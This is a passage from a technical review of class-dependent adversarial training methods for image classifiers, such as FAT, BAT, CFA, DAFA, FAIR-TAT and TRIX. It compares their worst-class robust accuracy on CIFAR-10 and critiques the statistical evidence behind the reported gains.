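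FAT's stopping rule also gives hard classes weaker attacks on average. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how many small PGD steps it takes to make a network misclassify images of each class, and found that classes with low robust accuracy needed fewer. Suppose each step changes a pixel by at most 2/255. If the network misclassifies a cat after two steps, the attack stops with no pixel changed by more than 4/255, while an automobile that the network keeps recognizing goes through the whole attack.

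Sun and colleagues built their own method, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), on a similar stopping rule. For each image $x$, BAT keeps two points from the path of the attack: $x^-$, the last version that the network classifies correctly, and $x^+$, the first version that it gets wrong. These boundary examples lie just on either side of the decision boundary. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x^-), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x^+)\big) + \alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U, f(x^-)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(U, f(x^+)\big)\Big]$$

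where $U$ gives every class the same probability. The first two terms are TRADES with boundary examples in place of the clean image and the full-strength attack. The terms weighted by $\alpha$ address a different imbalance. Attacks turn images into some classes much more often than into others, and the penalty discourages this by pulling the network's outputs near the boundary towards equal probabilities.

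Unlike FAT, BAT aims specifically to help the worst class. In Sun and colleagues' own test, with a 20-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18, it seemed to succeed:

| Method | Clean accuracy, average / worst class | Robust accuracy, average / worst class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 86.6% / 68.6% | 47.1% / 18.8% |
| FAT | 87.5% / 72.2% | 48.5% / 16.8% |
| TRADES ($\beta=6$) | 84.2% / 63.7% | 52.6% / 26.2% |
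| BAT without the equal-probability penalty | 85.0% / 71.2% | 52.1% / 26.1% |
| BAT | 87.1% / 74.1% | 55.5% / 29.7% |

The fourth row shows that the boundary examples alone raised worst-class clean accuracy by 7.5 points over TRADES but did not change worst-class robust accuracy. The worst class's entire gain in robust accuracy came from adding the penalty on the outputs, which is unrelated to how far the attack goes.

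### Larger radii for images that the network finds easy

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, use a formula in place of a search. For each image they compute the margin $m_i$, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The training radius is then

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\, e^{\alpha m_i}$$

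An image on the boundary has a margin of zero and gets the usual radius of 8/255. With $\alpha=0.58$, the value used for PGD training on CIFAR-10, the radius can range from 4.5/255 for an image the network confidently misclassifies to 14.3/255 for one it confidently classifies correctly. If the network gives a cat image a probability of 0.4 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the radius is 8.5/255. If it gives an automobile image 0.95 for automobile and 0.02 for the next class, the radius is 13.7/255. Within a class, the clearest images get the strongest attacks, and easy classes have more of these clear images.

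One argument for setting attack strength by image is that an attack of a given radius raises the loss more on images whose loss is already high, so a robust image needs a larger radius to provide a useful training example. The paper that makes this argument presents it as a general rule in its first theorem, but the rule can't hold for every network, because the rise in loss also depends on how sensitive the network is to pixel changes around each image. It is plausible as a rough tendency.

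A second version replaces the margin with a measure of spread:

$$d_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\big(p_k - p_y\big)^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, $y is the correct class and $C$ is the number of classes. The resulting radius is never below 8/255, and $d_i$ doesn't quite measure vulnerability. With ten classes, an image to which the network gives equal probabilities has $d_i=0$, while one that it assigns to a wrong class with certainty has $d_i=0.32$ and therefore gets a larger budget.

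Both versions improved average robustness. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the margin formula raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 50.0% with PGD training and from 49.0% to 50.7% with TRADES, while clean accuracy stayed within half a point. The training schedule also differs from the usual one, with a radius of only 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, so the gain can't be attributed to the formula alone. Because these figures are averages across classes, the gain could also have come mostly from the easy classes, which get the largest radii.

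The same study shows that weak tests can be misleading. MMA, an earlier method, trains on each image with the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. On a larger network, it scored one point higher than PGD training under a 20-step PGD attack, but 7.4 points lower under the stronger AutoAttack.

### The worst class under strong attacks

Other groups have measured the worst class under AutoAttack or A3 for FAT (Wei and colleagues) and BAT (Lee and colleagues). Two later papers on the type of attack by Medi, Jung and Keuper, *FAIR-TAT* (2024) and *TRIX* (2025), provide further comparisons. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255.

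| Method and baseline | Tested by | Worst class, baseline | Worst class, method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAT against PGD training | Wei and colleagues | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| FAT against PGD training | Medi and colleagues, *FAIR-TAT* | 15.4% | 16.0% |
| BAT against TRADES | Lee and colleagues | 21.3% | 17.8% |
| BAT against TRADES | Medi and colleagues, *FAIR-TAT* | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| BAT against TRADES | Medi and colleagues, *TRIX* | 23.1% | 18.5% |

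The worst class lost three to five points in three of the five comparisons and stayed about the same in the other two. The two ties come from networks at the end of training, when the ordinary baselines have already lost robustness on their worst class. BAT's advantage under plain PGD has disappeared. But BAT still had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods in the TRIX comparison, at 86.9% on average and 73.4% on the worst class, compared with 82.2% and 66.2% for TRADES.

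This pattern fits methods that stop an attack at the boundary. They remove the distorted images that interfere most with learning to recognize a clean cat, but they also give the network little practice against a full attack of 8/255 on cats. That is roughly the intended trade-off for adaptive training and FAT, which are both designed to improve clean accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues aim to improve average robustness, and only BAT is designed to help the worst class under attack.

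Wei and colleagues also object to per-image rules because, they say, an average over a class is a steadier signal than the result on one image. The arithmetic supports this. An attack on one image either succeeds or fails, and the result can flip from one epoch to the next. If 30% of a class's 5,000 training images withstand the attack, and the images vary independently, chance moves that share by only about 0.65 percentage points. Under CFA's update rule, that changes the budget by 0.05/255.

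The main reason FAT and BAT leave the worst class less robust is more likely to be which images get weaker attacks than how noisy the individual radii are. Much of that noise should cancel out, because each update to the network's weights averages over many images. CFA weakens the attack somewhat on every cat, whereas a stopping rule weakens it most on the cats nearest the boundary. These comparisons don't test the two explanations against each other, which could be done by giving cats the same average radius under both kinds of rule.

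### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Most of the training attacks described so far are untargeted: they raise the loss on the correct class and accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack, the type that Balaji and colleagues used on ImageNet, picks a wrong class $t$ in advance and moves the image towards it:

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \qquad\quad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

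At the same radius, a targeted attack is usually weaker than an untargeted one. An untargeted attack on an image of a cat can push it toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, often dog. A targeted attack may have to make the model classify the cat as a ship, and a radius of 8/255 may be too small for that. A trainer can therefore adjust an attack's strength by changing its target as well as its radius. The choice of target also determines which class boundary the attacked image approaches.

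Medi and colleagues motivate targeted training with an illustration of three classes, two hard ones close together and an easy one far from both. In untargeted training, the attack pushes images of each hard class towards the other and almost never towards the easy one. The network then moves its boundaries in favour of the easy class, which gains most. If some images of the hard classes are instead pushed towards the easy class during training, the network also has to learn to resist attacks in that direction.

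### FAIR-TAT

FAIR-TAT replaces the untargeted attack with a targeted one for every class, and chooses targets according to the network's mistakes. For each class $c$ it computes a false positive score, the share of all misclassified images that the network wrongly assigns to $c$:

$$s_c = \frac{\text{images of other classes classified as } c}{\text{all misclassified images}}$$

FAIR-TAT then draws a target class at random for each training image, in proportion to these scores and excluding the image's own class. If 30% of all mistakes are images misclassified as cats and 20% are images misclassified as dogs, a dog image gets cat as its target with probability $0.30/0.80 = 37.5\%$. The training loop updates the scores as the network changes.

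A class can have a high score even if it isn't hard to classify. In a set of publicly available robust networks, cat had high scores, as expected, but so did airplane, which has high robust accuracy. The scores also don't depend on the true classes of the misclassified images. If 30% of those images are misclassified as cats and 5% as automobiles, an automobile gets cat as its target with probability $0.30/0.95=31.6\%$, although networks rarely confuse the two. DAFA's pairwise probabilities would avoid this problem.

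FAIR-TAT often uses hard classes such as cat as attack targets, but it doesn't attack images from those classes more strongly. It adopts CFA's update rule with $\lambda_1=0.5$, which gives hard classes smaller radii than easy classes.

Aiming more attacks at the cat class may not help it. Dog images that the attack has moved towards cat still carry the label "dog", so training on them pushes the boundary further into the region classified as cat. In the three-class picture, it would be better to spread the targets evenly, which sends more hard-class images towards easy classes.

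Medi, Jung and Keuper trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18, and tested it at the end of training. In the paper's supplement, they report averages over five runs under AutoAttack. All the networks below use CFA's class-dependent radii, so the comparison is between untargeted and targeted attacks.

| Training method | Untargeted, average / worst class | FAIR-TAT, average / worst class |
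| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 45.7% / 15.4% | 45.0% / 18.7% |
| PGD training, CFA's weight averaging | 47.4% / 19.3% | 47.0% / 24.8% |
| TRADES | 49.8% / 18.7% | 48.6% / 20.8% |
| TRADES, CFA's weight averaging | 50.3% / 21.3% | 49.8% / 24.0% |
| FAT, CFA's weight averaging | 49.4% / 22.6% | 44.3% / 22.1% |

In the first four rows, accuracy on the worst class rose by 2.1 to 5.5 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.2 points or less. The combination with FAT lowered average accuracy by five points and did not improve the worst class, perhaps because two weak attacks are too weak together. On CIFAR-100, where the paper reports average accuracy over the hardest tenth of the classes, FAIR-TAT with TRADES raised it from 1.7% to 4.8%.

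Oddly, the gain disappears under plain PGD, which is a weaker test. The worst class stayed at about 19.6% for PGD training and fell from 25.9% to 25.5% for TRADES. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, which a network trained on targeted attacks might handle better. That can't be the whole explanation, because the worst class also gained seven points under Square Attack alone. Because the size of the improvement depends so much on the attack, a gain of two or three points is hard to interpret.

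### Constant radii against smaller radii for hard classes

The supplement also reports networks trained with the same radius for every class, which allows a direct test of CFA's update rule, with and without targeted attacks. The figures below are for plain PGD on CIFAR-10. The last three rows add CFA's weight averaging.

| Attack during training | Constant radius, average / worst class | Smaller radii for hard classes, average / worst class |
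| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | 45.6% / 16.9% | 48.2% / 19.6% |
| Targeted, all wrong classes equally likely | 43.6% / 19.0% | 46.2% / 18.4% |
| Targeted, by false positive score | 43.5% / 17.7% | 46.6% / 19.7% |
| Untargeted, averaged weights | 48.3% / 21.8% | 50.1% / 22.8% |
| Targeted equally, averaged weights | 45.9% / 23.0% | 47.8% / 23.3% |
| Targeted by score, averaged weights | 44.8% / 22.3% | 48.3% / 24.6% |

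Average robust accuracy rose by 2 to 3.5 points in every row. Worst-class accuracy rose by up to 2.7 points in five rows and fell by 0.6 in the other. The standard deviation of worst-class accuracy across runs ranged from about half a point to three points, so most of these changes could be chance, though gains in five of six rows suggest a small real benefit.

However, the benefit may come from a larger average radius rather than from smaller radii for hard classes. CFA's rule can raise the average above 8/255, especially with targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand. In the supplement, FAIR-TAT's radii end up larger than those of CFA with untargeted attacks. With targeted attacks, class-dependent radii also lowered average clean accuracy from 87.3% to about 85%, as a stronger attack overall would. All these networks come from the end of training, where Wei and colleagues found that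 every class gains from a larger radius. A fair test would compare CFA's radii with a constant radius equal to their average.

The choice of targets matters even less. Choosing targets with equal probability did slightly better on the worst class than drawing them by false positive score when the radii were constant, as expected from the three-class picture, but slightly worse when the radii depended on the class. These differences are all between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

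### TRIX

A year later, the same three researchers took the opposite position on hard classes. TRIX gives them the stronger type of attack and the larger radius. It builds on TRADES and uses DAFA's formula for class weights. Training on CIFAR-10 has two stages:

1. For the first 70 epochs, compute the class weights for each batch from the network's outputs on clean images. Classes with above-average weight face untargeted attacks. The others face targeted attacks, with a wrong class chosen at random for each image.
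2. After epoch 70, compute the weights once more, this time from outputs on attacked images, and keep them fixed. Continue with the mixture of attacks, but multiply each class's radius and clean loss by its weight, as in DAFA.

With the weights from the earlier three-class example (1.33 for cat, 0.85 for dog and 0.82 for ship), only cat images would face untargeted attacks. Dog images would get the same weaker treatment as ship images, although dogs are much harder to classify than ships.

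Medi and colleagues argue that networks quickly learn to ignore the fragile features of strong classes, so weak attacks are enough for training on those classes, whereas weak classes keep relying on fragile features and need stronger attacks. As their first evidence, they test a network trained with TRADES at increasing attack radii and find that accuracy on cats, birds and deer falls faster than accuracy on automobiles and trucks. This shows that the weak classes are vulnerable, but not that stronger training attacks would make them less so. A supporter of CFA could read the same results as a sign that strong attacks are too much for those classes.

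A second, more directly relevant experiment compared two networks class by class at a test radius of 4/255, one trained with untargeted TRADES and the other with targeted attacks on all classes. The network trained with targeted attacks did worse on weak classes such as cat and dog and slightly better on strong ones. This supports using untargeted attacks for weak classes, but the experiment changed training for all classes at once, as did the sweeps of a shared radius.

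The paper also offers a theorem about how hard it is to separate one class from all the others, which it likens to untargeted training. The theorem places the classes at equal intervals on a line and requires a linear score that is higher for one class than for every other. No such score exists for a class in the middle, since a straight line can't be higher at 1 than at both 0 and 2. The case for TRIX therefore rests on its experiments.

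These are the results under A3 at 8/255, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset and network | TRADES, average / worst class | DAFA, average / worst class | TRIX, average / worst class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.7% / 23.1% | 49.5% / 30.2% | 49.1% / 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 49.9% / 23.4% | 49.5% / 30.3% | 49.2% / 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 50.1% / 24.1% | 51.9% / 33.2% | 52.1% / 34.6% |
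| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.6% / 1.5% | 25.1% / 2.4% | 25.4% / 2.9% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 29.9% / 7.6% | 29.9% / 10.6% | 29.9% / 11.0% |

TRIX raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class by 8 to 10 points over TRADES, but DAFA alone accounts for most of that gain. TRIX's lead over DAFA was 2.5 points on the first network, 0.7 on the second and 1.4 on the third, with standard deviations of about one point for each method. In the same comparison on a ResNet-18, CFA reached 26.9% on the worst class and FAIR-TAT 28.1%. The paper gives inconsistent descriptions of these figures, calling them both averages over the last five epochs and the highest worst-class accuracy among the final checkpoints. Choosing the highest would inflate the results of every method whose worst-class accuracy fluctuates.

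A further test separates the effect of attack type from the rest of TRIX. Under plain PGD on CIFAR-10, ordinary TRADES had a worst-class robust accuracy of 26.8%. Mixing targeted and untargeted attacks, with equal radii and loss weights, raised it to 28.2% but lowered the average by 0.6 points. When the radii varied by class and the loss weights stayed equal, the mixture lowered worst-class accuracy from 31.2% to 30.7%. When the loss weights also varied by class, the mixture raised it from 36.5% to 38.9%. The effect changes sign with the other settings and never exceeds two and a half points, so it is too small to establish from a single table without error bars.

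## How much of the improvement comes from the budgets themselves

CFA and DAFA both change other settings along with the budgets, so their overall gains don't measure the effect of the budgets alone. Wei and colleagues, who developed CFA, and Lee and colleagues, who developed DAFA, also trained networks with one component at a time. On CIFAR-10, the budgets alone add roughly one to three points of worst-class robust accuracy. Most of the remaining gain comes from loss weights in DAFA and from averaging network weights in CFA.

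### One component at a time

The table gives worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255. The second class-dependent setting is the regularization weight β in CFA and the loss weight in DAFA. None of these networks uses weight averaging. The CFA rows use AutoAttack on a PreAct ResNet-18, and the DAFA rows use A3.

| Method and baseline | Baseline | Budgets alone | Second setting alone | Both |
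| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFA, PGD training | 20.1% | 22.8% | – | – |
| CFA, FAT | 17.2% | 18.9% | – | – |
| CFA, TRADES | 21.7% | 22.5% | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| DAFA, TRADES, ResNet-18 | 21.31% | 23.64% | 28.10% | 30.53% |
| DAFA, TRADES, PreAct ResNet-18 | 21.50% | 23.65% | 28.49% | 30.89% |
| DAFA, TRADES, WideResNet-28 | 26.24% | 28.81% | 30.31% | 34.24% |

Budgets alone helped in all six rows, although CFA gives hard classes smaller budgets and DAFA gives them larger ones.

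In DAFA's ResNet-18 results, the budgets alone added 2.3 points, the loss weights alone added 6.8, and the two together added 9.2. The combined gain is almost exactly the sum of the separate gains, so the budgets account for about a quarter of the improvement. They matter more on the larger WideResNet-28, where the budgets alone added 2.6 points, the loss weights alone added 4.1, and the two together added 8.0. Adding budgets to a network that already had loss weights therefore added 3.9 points.

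DAFA's budgets cost little elsewhere. Average robust accuracy fell by 0.3 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the WideResNet-28. Worst-class clean accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less on the PreAct ResNet-18 and the WideResNet-28, whereas loss weights alone raised it by 2.6 and 1.1 points. (With PGD training, the same budgets hurt the worst class.)

The effect of CFA's budgets depends more on the baseline. They added 2.7 points with PGD training but 0.8 with TRADES, and adding them to class-dependent β gained 0.3 points, or three test images. The budgets also differ slightly across the three CFA rows, because Wei and colleagues set the constant $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 for PGD training, 0.3 for TRADES and 0.7 for FAT. A class keeps the usual budget of 8/255 if the model correctly classifies 50% of its training images under attack in PGD training, 70% in TRADES and 30% in FAT.

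CFA also reports PGD training results for five values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.3 to 0.7. All five improved average and worst-class robust accuracy, and 0.5 did best. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases every budget by 3.2/255, before the feedback loop offsets part of the increase. If CFA's budgets helped only by raising the average attack strength, the lowest setting should have helped little or not at all. This is some evidence that how the budget is divided among classes matters too, but we can't be sure without the average radius of each run.

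### What weight averaging adds to CFA

Ordinary weight averaging in these experiments starts at epoch 50. After every epoch, the averaged network becomes 85% of its old weights plus 15% of the current ones, so the latest five epochs make up 56% of it. CFA's fairness-aware version does the same but skips an epoch if the worst class falls below 20% robust accuracy on validation images. Wei and colleagues measured both versions with equal budgets for every class:

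| Baseline | No averaging | Ordinary averaging | Fairness-aware averaging | Full CFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 20.1% | 21.3% | 23.1% | 24.4% |
| TRADES | 21.7% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 26.5% |
| FAT | 17.2% | 18.3% | 19.9% | 20.9% |

Fairness-aware averaging alone raised worst-class accuracy by 3.0 points with PGD training and 3.4 with TRADES, out of total gains of 4.3 and 4.8. The fifth column adds the class-dependent settings to the method in the fourth. For PGD training and FAT, these settings are only the budgets, which added 1.3 and 1.0 points. Without averaging, the budgets added 2.7 points to PGD training, so the gains from the two components partly overlap.

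Skipping epochs can make such a difference because worst-class accuracy is very unstable. In one PGD training run, Wei and colleagues found that it often changed by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs, while average robust accuracy changed by less than one. At epoch 108 the network reached its highest average, 53.2%, with 23.5% on the worst class. Two epochs later the average was 52.6% and the worst class was at 28.1%. That 4.6-point difference is larger than the whole gain from CFA with PGD training.

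These swings probably come from small shifts in the boundaries between similar classes. If an update moves the boundary between cat and dog towards the cats, the network classifies fewer cats and more dogs correctly, and average accuracy hardly changes. Rejecting the epochs that were bad for cats makes the averaged boundaries more favourable to them.

The filter is imprecise because it uses 2% of the training images, or 100 per class, which gives a standard error of about 4 points near the threshold. If the worst class has a true robust accuracy of 24%, its measured accuracy on the validation images will fall below 20% about one time in seven.

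Lee and colleagues re-ran CFA with its original code and training schedule, and ran DAFA on the same schedule. These are the worst-class figures under A3:

| Class-dependent settings (TRADES) | No averaging | Ordinary averaging | Fairness-aware averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.42% | 22.16% | – |
| CFA's budgets and β | 22.58% | 23.16% | 27.62% |
| DAFA's budgets and loss weights | 29.68% | 29.95% | 30.48% |

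Without averaging, CFA's budgets and β together added 2.2 points, almost the same as the 2.1 that Wei and colleagues reported. With ordinary averaging, the budgets and β added 1.0 point. Replacing ordinary averaging with fairness-aware averaging added another 4.5 points, much more than the 0.9 that Wei and colleagues found for the same replacement with equal budgets.

The gain also came with a drop in clean accuracy from 81.7% to 79.8%. In adversarial training, clean accuracy tends to rise late in training as the network starts to overfit, so the drop suggests that the average consists mostly of earlier epochs. Lee and colleagues measured these networks after the second drop in the learning rate. If the worst class often fell below the threshold by then, the filter would have rejected most new epochs and worked much like early stopping.

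DAFA gained only 0.5 points from the same replacement. Its worst-class accuracy is already near 30%, well above the threshold, so the filter should reject few epochs. On STL-10, fairness-aware averaging barely changed CFA's worst-class accuracy, which rose from 7.63% to 7.69%.

The re-run's table has no result for a network trained on the same schedule with equal budgets and fairness-aware averaging. Without that result, we can't tell how much CFA's budgets and β contribute to the 27.62%.

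### How large the gains are compared with noise

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a robust accuracy of 22% on one class has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points from sampling. Comparisons between networks are somewhat more precise because the networks are tested on the same images, which cancels part of the error.

Results also vary between training runs, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Over five runs, Wei and colleagues found a standard deviation in worst-class accuracy of 1.3 points for PGD training and 0.5 for TRADES, but they don't report one for budgets alone. The 2.7-point gain with PGD training looks too large to be chance, while the 0.8-point gain with TRADES is much less certain.

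DAFA's evidence is stronger on this point. Lee and colleagues averaged each figure over 15 networks, five from each of three runs. On a ResNet-18, worst-class accuracy varied by about 1.2 points around its average for TRADES and 0.9 with DAFA's budgets, and DAFA's average was 2.3 points higher. The gains on the other two architectures were 2.2 and 2.6 points. Gains this similar are unlikely to come from luck in training, although all three architectures were tested on the same images.

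Some of the small error margins in their re-run are less reliable than others. For CFA with fairness-aware averaging, the published spread in worst-class accuracy is 0.04 points, or less than half a test image. Three separately trained networks are unlikely to agree that closely. The spread was probably measured across neighbouring epochs of one run, where the averaged weights change very little, in which case it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Wei and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.4 points across five full CFA runs with TRADES.

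The choice of checkpoint adds another difficulty. If 20 checkpoints differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the best will exceed the average by about 2.4 points. Wei and colleagues pick the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy, for baselines and CFA alike. This rule favours networks whose worst-class accuracy fluctuates a lot, because their best checkpoint is further above their average. It may therefore understate the benefit of weight averaging, which removes most of the fluctuation.

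CIFAR-100 can't show an effect of this size on a single class, because each test image changes the class's accuracy by one percentage point. When Lee and colleagues repeated the CFA comparison on CIFAR-100, all the variants of TRADES, CFA and DAFA had worst-class accuracies between 1.1% and 2.2%.

The lowest of many noisy results is also misleadingly low. If ten classes all have a true robust accuracy of 5% and each is tested on 100 images, the worst of the ten will score about 2% on average. A method could raise this score without protecting any class better, either by making results less variable or by luck.

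Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes but only 50 test images in each, so Wei and colleagues report average accuracy over the worst fifth of the classes. Compared with ordinary weight averaging, full CFA raised this average from 4.2% to 5.2% with PGD training and from 4.1% to 5.5% with TRADES, at a test radius of 4/255. These gains again reflect the combined effect of the budgets and CFA's other components.

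### Later tests by other groups

Several groups have since tested CFA or DAFA on CIFAR-10. The table compares their worst-class results for networks of about the same size.

| Tested by | Attack | TRADES | CFA with TRADES | DAFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | AutoAttack | 21.7% | 26.5% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | A3 | 21.3% | 27.6% | 30.5% |
| Medi and colleagues, *TRIX* | A3 | 23.1% | 26.9% | 30.2% |
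| Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack | 25.9% | 26.7% | 29.0% |

The groups' results for CFA differ by at most 1.1 points and those for DAFA by at most 1.5, but their results for the TRADES baseline differ by up to 4.6. The groups therefore agree fairly well on how robust CFA and DAFA are, and disagree mostly on how robust the baseline is. Zhao and colleagues used the TRADES version of CFA, so their TRADES network is the right baseline for their CFA results.

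Differences in training schedule probably don't explain the variation in the baseline. Lee and colleagues trained TRADES on five schedules, including those of CFA and FRL, and its worst-class accuracy stayed between 20.4% and 21.5%. Checkpoint choice is a more likely cause, but it can't explain all of the variation, because Wei and colleagues rank checkpoints in the same way as Zhao and colleagues and found a much lower baseline over five runs. All the worst-class figures from Zhao and colleagues correspond to whole numbers of test images, as they would if each came from a single network. Their TRADES network may have scored unusually well by chance.

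CFA's clean accuracy also depends on its training schedule. When Lee and colleagues trained CFA on DAFA's shorter, 110-epoch schedule, its average clean accuracy was 76.8%, down from 79.8% on its own schedule, while its worst-class robust accuracy was similar (27.0% versus 27.6%). TRADES had an average clean accuracy of 82.0% on the 110-epoch schedule.

Results on other networks and datasets are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues measured average accuracy on the hardest tenth of the classes in CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18, TRADES reached 3.2%, DAFA 4.0% and CFA 4.9%. With the smaller MobileNet-v2, TRADES and CFA both reached 3.2%, and DAFA did worse.

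The CIFAR-10 result for CFA on MobileNet-v2, a rise in worst-class accuracy from 22.1% to 23.9%, is hard to trust because the network's average accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (50.7%) than under CW (48.6%), a single attack that is normally weaker.

### Gains with the same budget for every class

Zhi and colleagues did not test CFA or DAFA, but their own method, CODAT, shows how far loss weights can go without any change to the budgets. It gives most weight to the classes with the highest loss under attack. With $R_k$ for the average loss of class $k$, $\bar R$ for the average over all $K$ classes and $s$ for the standard deviation between classes, the weight is

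$$p_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right)$$

The constant $\eta$ limits how far the weights can move away from equality. At $\eta=0.3$, the value used for a ResNet-18, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above average gets 2.1 times the usual weight. These weights make the weighted loss as high as the limit allows, so training against them amounts to minimizing

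$$\bar R + \sqrt{\eta}\,s$$

which is the average loss plus a penalty on differences between classes.

Under AutoAttack, CODAT reached 32.3% accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class, compared with 18.8% for PGD training and 24.5% for TRADES. Its average robust accuracy was 46.6%, about the same as for PGD training but three points below TRADES. Using only DAFA's loss weights improved the worst class less but kept the average within half a point of TRADES.

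Zhao and colleagues keep the same radius for every class and change the training labels instead. A large robust network provides the labels for training a smaller one, as probabilities for all classes, and these probabilities are more sharply concentrated for classes on which the smaller network does worse. Under AutoAttack, a similar method without this adjustment reached 25.5% accuracy on the worst class and 51.3% on average. With the adjustment, accuracy was 31.0% on the worst class and 50.3% on average.

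The worst class can therefore improve substantially without class-dependent budgets. Adding them may still help, as it did when Lee and colleagues combined them with loss weights.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

DAFA's test of budgets alone with TRADES comes closest so far to isolating their effect. It kept β and the loss weights equal across classes, kept the average budget at 8/255, used no weight averaging and did not select checkpoints. But it tested budgets in one direction only. CFA's test with PGD training also changed only the radii, but it did not hold their average fixed.

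A direct comparison of the two approaches would train networks with smaller, equal and larger budgets for hard classes, and keep the following the same:

- the training loss, including β and the weight of each class
- the average radius over all training images
- the network, training images, schedule and any weight averaging
- the test attack, and a rule for choosing the checkpoint that doesn't use test images

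A further set of networks could be trained with the same ten radii assigned to classes at random. If these networks did just as well, the benefit would come from varying the attack strengths and not from matching them to the classes. The results should also cover all ten classes, because changing the budgets may change which class is worst.

The number of runs matters as much as the design of the experiment. If worst-class accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, an experiment needs about seven runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. It needs 27 runs of each to detect a difference of 1 point, which is about what CFA's budgets add to PGD training with fairness-aware averaging.

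## Why opposite budget rules can both help the worst class

CFA gives hard classes smaller budgets, while DAFA gives them larger ones. Splitting the results by training loss reduces the apparent conflict. The table shows how much worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed, in percentage points, when only the budgets varied by class.

| Training loss | Smaller budgets for hard classes (CFA) | Larger budgets for hard classes (DAFA) |
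| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | +2.7 | −3.0 |
| TRADES | +0.8 | +2.3 |

The two groups agree that hard classes do better with smaller budgets in PGD training. They disagree only about TRADES training, where CFA's gain is so small that it could be due to chance.

### Training with and without clean images

Lee and colleagues tried each part of DAFA with PGD training as well as with TRADES. These are their results under A3, again on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255:

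| Settings that vary by class | Clean accuracy, average / worst class | Robust accuracy, average / worst class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.66% / 64.55% | 48.65% / 18.27% |
| Budgets | 83.12% / 54.91% | 48.94% / 15.24% |
| Loss weights | 84.68% / 69.11% | 48.53% / 25.45% |
| Both | 83.93% / 67.40% | 48.02% / 21.83% |

DAFA's budgets hurt the worst class whether or not the loss weights also varied, mostly by lowering its accuracy on clean images. If the worst class is the same one in both columns (it is usually cat), about 28% of the images that the network recognized when clean were still classified correctly under attack, with or without DAFA's budgets. Robust accuracy fell because the network recognized fewer clean images.

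Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of clean images in PGD training. A larger budget moves the training images of cats further from the originals, and with ten classes, the region that the network assigns to some third class can then spread over the clean cat images. TRADES counters this with a clean loss term, which trains the network to classify those images as cats.

This account applies to hard classes in particular, such as cats. A network that withstands the strongest attack must also classify the clean image correctly, because the clean image lies inside the ball that the attack searches. But an adversarially trained network fails on most attacked cats. When it fails on the attacked version of an image, TRADES still rewards it for classifying the clean version correctly, while PGD training does not.

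The damage doesn't appear with only two classes. When Lee and colleagues repeated their bird-and-cat experiment with PGD training, the class with the larger budget again did better on both clean and attacked images. They attribute this to the lack of a third class that could spread into the gap. But two classes are much easier to learn than ten, so the network may fail on fewer attacked images for that reason. Lee and colleagues infer the third class's role from the fall in clean accuracy. A test with cats, dogs and birds would help separate the two explanations, as would counting which classes the network assigned to the clean cat images it no longer classified correctly.

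They did test whether images close to the originals remove the harm. In their version of adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup), the network trains on a random point between the clean image and the attacked one,

$$x + \alpha\delta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

with the correct label. DAFA's budgets then raised worst-class robust accuracy by about 2 points, to 16.4%, instead of lowering it by 3. Average robust accuracy barely moved, from 41.6% to 41.8%.

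The change of sign supports their account, but AVmixup also weakens the attack. If $\alpha$ is equally likely to take any value, the average perturbation is half its usual size. The resulting networks were about 7 points less robust on average than networks trained with plain PGD. Perhaps a larger budget helped cats because the attacks on them had become too weak. A better test would add a clean loss term to PGD training and keep the attacked images at full strength.

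The training loss also can't explain CFA's results by itself. Smaller budgets helped more under PGD training than under TRADES, as one would expect if large budgets do most harm when the loss includes no clean images. But smaller budgets didn't hurt under TRADES, even though larger budgets helped there.

### Early and late checkpoints

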